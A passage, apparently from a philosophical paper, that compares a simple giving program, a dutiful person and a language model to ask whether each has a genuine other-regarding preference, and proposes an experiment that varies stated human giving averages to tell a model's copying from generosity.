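| Persists when no norm applies | Yes | No | Gives whatever people give |
| Stable across descriptions | Yes | While the same duty applies | While people give the same amount |
| Independent of approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program meets three of the criteria perfectly, yet it clearly has no other-regarding preference. It would hand over $50 even if the recipient already had a million dollars or would never receive the money. Counting how many criteria a chooser meets would therefore be a mistake.

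A slightly better program is more difficult. Suppose it has *m* dollars, the recipient has *y*, and each dollar given becomes *r* dollars. The program gives

*g* = (*m* − *y*) / (1 + *r*)

whenever the result is positive, which makes the payoffs equal. With $100, a recipient who has nothing and a threefold return, it gives $25. It responds to what the recipient gets, so a strict behaviourist would have to say that it prefers equal payoffs. Dennett wouldn't need to, because the formula already explains everything it does. A dispositionalist could add that it has only one way to help. If the transfer failed and a voucher would work, the program would do nothing. A language model could send the voucher, which is one reason to take the possibility of a preference more seriously in its case.

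The dutiful person does have a preference, which may be strong. She gives in secret, at a real cost, because she wants to do what is right. But if everyone, including her, agreed that she could properly keep the money, she would keep it. She ultimately wants to do her duty, and she gives the recipient money because her duty requires it.

The case is harder if she believes that she always has a duty to make other people better off. Her norm would then apply in every situation, and she would give whenever an altruist would. A behaviourist would see no difference between them. Dietrich and List would allow that there is one, and would look for it in evidence other than her choices, such as her honest account of why she gave. If a model had an equally general norm, its written reasons would be weaker evidence than her account, and evidence from its internal states might be more useful.

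The model that gives 28%, the published average for people, is the easiest to mistake for a generous one because it can seem to respond to recipients' needs. People give more to the needy, so a model that copies people will too. To distinguish copying from generosity, a researcher could keep the recipient's description and payoffs the same, but tell the model in some runs that people typically give 10% in this situation and in others that they give 45%. If its gifts moved to $10 and $45 out of $100, the model would be matching what people do, and any concern for the recipient reflected in those amounts would be people's rather than its own. If its gifts stayed near $28, the model would not be copying the stated average, though it might still be repeating the published one. The researcher would then need to change what the recipient gets while keeping the stated average fixed.
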